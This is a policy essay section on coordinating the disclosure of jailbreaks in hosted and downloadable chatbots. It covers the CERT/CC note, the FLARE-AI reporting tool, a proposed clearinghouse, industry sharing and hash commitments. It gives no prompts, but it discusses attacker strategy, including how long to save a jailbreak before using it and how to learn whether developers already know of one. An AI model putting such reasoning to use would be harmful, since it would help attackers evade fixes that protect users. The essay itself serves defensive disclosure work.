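In 2025, the CERT Coordination Center notified seven companies about the same two jailbreaks before publishing a note on them. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes the techniques, which worked on most of the leading chatbots with almost the same wording. The centre notified five companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published the note on April 25, so the first five companies had 50 days' notice and X had 17.

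Of the seven companies, only DeepSeek has a statement in the note. DeepSeek thanked the reporter but called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture. CERT/CC could not make the companies it reached answer. The note says various companies changed their services to block the techniques but doesn't name them, so the public can't tell which ones fixed anything. Cullen, who wrote the note, also covered an earlier jailbreak that affected only ChatGPT. In that case, OpenAI sent a statement and mitigated the problem.

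During the embargo, the two companies that host their models may finish their repairs weeks apart. When one software maker releases a patch early, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then target a slower maker's customers. A change to a hosted model gives attackers much less to study, so the faster company can block the jailbreak immediately and say nothing about it until the slower one has finished. Neither company needs an extra 30 days for users to install the repair.

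The developer of a downloadable model can't repair the copies people already have, so no embargo is long enough for every copy to be fixed. A business that runs a copy for its customers could add its own classifier if the coordinator warned it, but someone who wants to misuse the model wouldn't add one.

Deciding when the jailbreak is fixed is also hard. A software maker can often point to the faulty code and show that it is gone, while an AI developer can only show that attempts now fail. If testers try the jailbreak 100 times after the repair and never succeed, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A slightly different version might work much more often. The coordinator would need a definition of "fixed" that covers a range of variants, and might have to reopen the case when someone finds a new one.

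The researcher probably can't publish the prompts even after the companies have made repairs. They could publish the companies' names, the dates of the report and the repairs, and a general description of the danger. The notices in the trial that Willis announced are a good model for this.

### Standard reports and a coordination centre

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise the 2025 paper *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, whose 34 authors include people from Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and several universities. The paper proposes a standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI systems, in which the finder would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy it violates. If the flaw is a harmful answer, the finder would also measure how often it occurs, which would help with the problem of repeated attempts.

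A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could help, including model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would tell the public after a delay and handle developers' requests for more time. The paper also proposes that developers pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws, and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules.

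The centre is still a proposal, but some of the people who proposed it have since built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, released in July 2026. While developing it, they compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to *FLARE-AI*, the systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

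FLARE-AI requires six answers and shows further questions only when relevant. It turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' computers can read. The finder can choose who receives the report, or download it and send it privately. If the finder downloads it to send privately, the tool doesn't store or forward it.

One possible recipient is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports can enter VINCE, where specialists review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. The specialists can also give a flaw a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that everyone refers to it the same way.

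At launch, the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so it had no record of getting problems fixed. It also suggests recipients automatically, and these can include incident databases that publish what they receive, so someone reporting a dangerous jailbreak would need to check the list before sending.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would do more than a routing tool. It would be separate from the government clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026 for software flaws. Theirs would accept jailbreaks all year, check the identity of everyone who submitted one, and grade every jailbreak on the same scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.

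After the embargo, the finder could publish a general account and collect a developer-funded bounty. The clearinghouse would publish statistics on the number and severity of jailbreaks found in each model and how long the developer took to fix them. Outsiders now know little about repair times beyond what developers choose to reveal, so these figures alone would make the clearinghouse valuable.

Nobody has yet built it, and developers have reasons not to join. They would be paying for reports of weaknesses in their own models, and someone else would decide how serious those weaknesses were. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard FLARE-AI as a first step but note that it too depends on developers choosing to take part.

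The identity checks would discourage researchers who fear a lawsuit, some of whom might use FLARE-AI because it allows anonymous reports. But without the checks, an attacker could submit a technique just to learn whether developers already know about it.

### What the companies share with each other

The largest developers already exchange jailbreaks in private. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had signed by March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum had previously helped warn researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published.

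The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have since shared whole collections of jailbreaks and used them to improve their safeguards. This is more than the public proposals have achieved. But the Forum doesn't say how many jailbreaks members shared or how many repairs they made, so outsiders can't measure the arrangement's success. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement.

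Six companies took part in the first phase: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The developers of Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, although CERT/CC's 2025 note listed all three chatbots among those affected. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers.

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum warned that companies would share less if sharing could create a legal duty to report to a regulator. This is a serious objection to the proposed clearinghouse, which would notify governments and developers of a jailbreak at the same time. After the Fable 5 shutdown, developers have good reason to worry about how officials might react. But independent researchers can't submit anything to the Forum's channel, and the public has to rely on the members' claims that it works. As a compromise, a clearinghouse could at first give governments only the severity rating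 and the affected models, then share the technique later if they needed it.

### Proving that a finding exists without revealing it

A finder who stays quiet during an embargo can use a cryptographic commitment to help prove later what they knew and when. The finder writes a description of the flaw and runs it through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different hash. It is practically impossible to recover the document from its hash or to create a second document with the same hash.

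The finder publishes only the hash at first. After the repair, they publish the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, did this for software flaws that Anthropic's model had found, more than 99% of which still had no patch. They point out that until the finder reveals the document, the hash proves nothing about its contents, and the file could even be empty.

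Anthropic now keeps a public list of these hashes. On November 2, the list had 7,349 entries for flaws Anthropic had reported or planned to report (Anthropic, 2026). By then it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 software projects and knew of patches for 629. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers the project's name, the type of flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the initial severity ratings, among other details. The list shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic notifies the software's maintainers, and Anthropic adds the project's name once the disclosure period ends.

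The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic acknowledges that a date can be earlier than the day the hash appeared on the list. To prove the timing independently, an outsider needs a saved copy of the page.

A public list makes it easier to hold a company to its promises. In June 2026, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had left ten findings undisclosed past the 90-day deadline. He also found flaws that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests someone else had found them first. Anthropic has published many more findings since then.

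Jailbreaks are less suited to this method because it may never be safe to reveal the document, and a commitment that the finder never opens proves nothing to the public. The finder could instead open it privately for an auditor, who would confirm the date and publish a general statement. If the jailbreak is short, the finder also needs to add random characters to the document before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who guessed the wording could confirm the guess by calculating the hash.

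A transcript of a jailbreak is also easy to fake. A sceptic can check a reported software flaw by installing the old version and running the attack, but outsiders cannot test the original version of a hosted model once the developer has repaired it. To verify a jailbreak, someone independent would need to reproduce it before the repair, or the developer would need to keep the old model available for testing.

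Commitments would still help in a dispute like Barton-Cooper's with xAI. A researcher could publish a hash on the day they reported a jailbreak. If an attacker used the same technique a year later, an auditor could confirm that the researcher had known about it, and the automated reply would show that the company had received a report.

Comparing hashes can't measure how often different people find the same jailbreak, because two descriptions of one technique would produce unrelated hashes. Even Anthropic, which could read all its documents, had to lower its totals in November after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates. A trusted organisation could measure rediscovery by reading the reports, but then it would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks.

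### The case against wider sharing

A collection like that would be a tempting target for thieves. The Shadow Brokers' leak showed that even the NSA could lose control of its secret tools, and a small non-profit would probably have weaker security. The proposed clearinghouse would also host shared data for training classifiers, so a thief might get many related techniques at once. The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by deleting prompts once developers confirmed receiving them, but that would make it harder to check later whether a repair still worked.

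Each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. Dahlman advises assuming that anyone who receives the details might pass them on. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak during the embargo, the total risk is about 3% with three recipients and about 18% with 20. This is a good reason to send the full technique only to developers whose models it affects. App makers that use a hosted model generally don't need it, because the model's developer can fix the problem for them.

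Short embargoes may end before a developer can fix the problem. Dahlman notes that the open-source security lists he was writing to allow at most 14 days. Anthropic estimates that a fundamental weakness in a model's safeguards could take months to repair, so a coordinator that published the technique on a fixed date might give attackers a jailbreak that still worked. To keep pressure on developers, the coordinator could instead announce at the deadline that a named company still has an unfixed jailbreak, and keep the technique secret for as long as necessary.

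A central organisation might also be overwhelmed. *Policy Pulse* reports that in April 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database stopped adding details to about 29,000 older entries, after submissions grew by 263% since 2020. A bill in Congress would add AI systems to the same database and create a federal process for reporting their flaws, which might only increase the backlog unless the database gets more staff.

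These objections are stronger against sharing techniques than against sharing information about them, such as dates, severity ratings and repair times. That information would help customers and governments without helping an attacker much, so a cautious system could start with it.

### Whether any of this would change an attacker's behaviour

Better reporting procedures might persuade someone who is undecided between reporting a jailbreak and selling it, particularly if they offered money. A shorter form won't persuade someone who intends to attack, so better procedures affect committed attackers only indirectly, through what other people report.

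The essay's formula for saved jailbreaks gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months and half of the risk of losing it comes from other people's reports. If those reports doubled, the half-life would fall to eight months and the best wait would fall from 13 months to about seven. It would take seven times the original number of reports to cut the half-life to three months, at which point there is almost no reason to wait. Better reporting would therefore probably make attackers save jailbreaks for less time, but would not by itself stop them from saving any.

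Developers could fix more jailbreaks if they told each other about the ones they found. Suppose a jailbreak works on three hosted models from different developers, and each developer has an independent 50% chance of finding and fixing it within a year. Without sharing, there is an 88% chance that it still works on at least one model at the end of the year. If the first developer to find it tells the others and they all fix it, the chance falls to 13%. The real difference would be smaller, because developers don't always act on warnings and some don't belong to any sharing arrangement.

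Better reporting would least hinder a well-funded team that can replace a lost jailbreak in a few days, unless developers used the shared reports to fix the underlying weakness.
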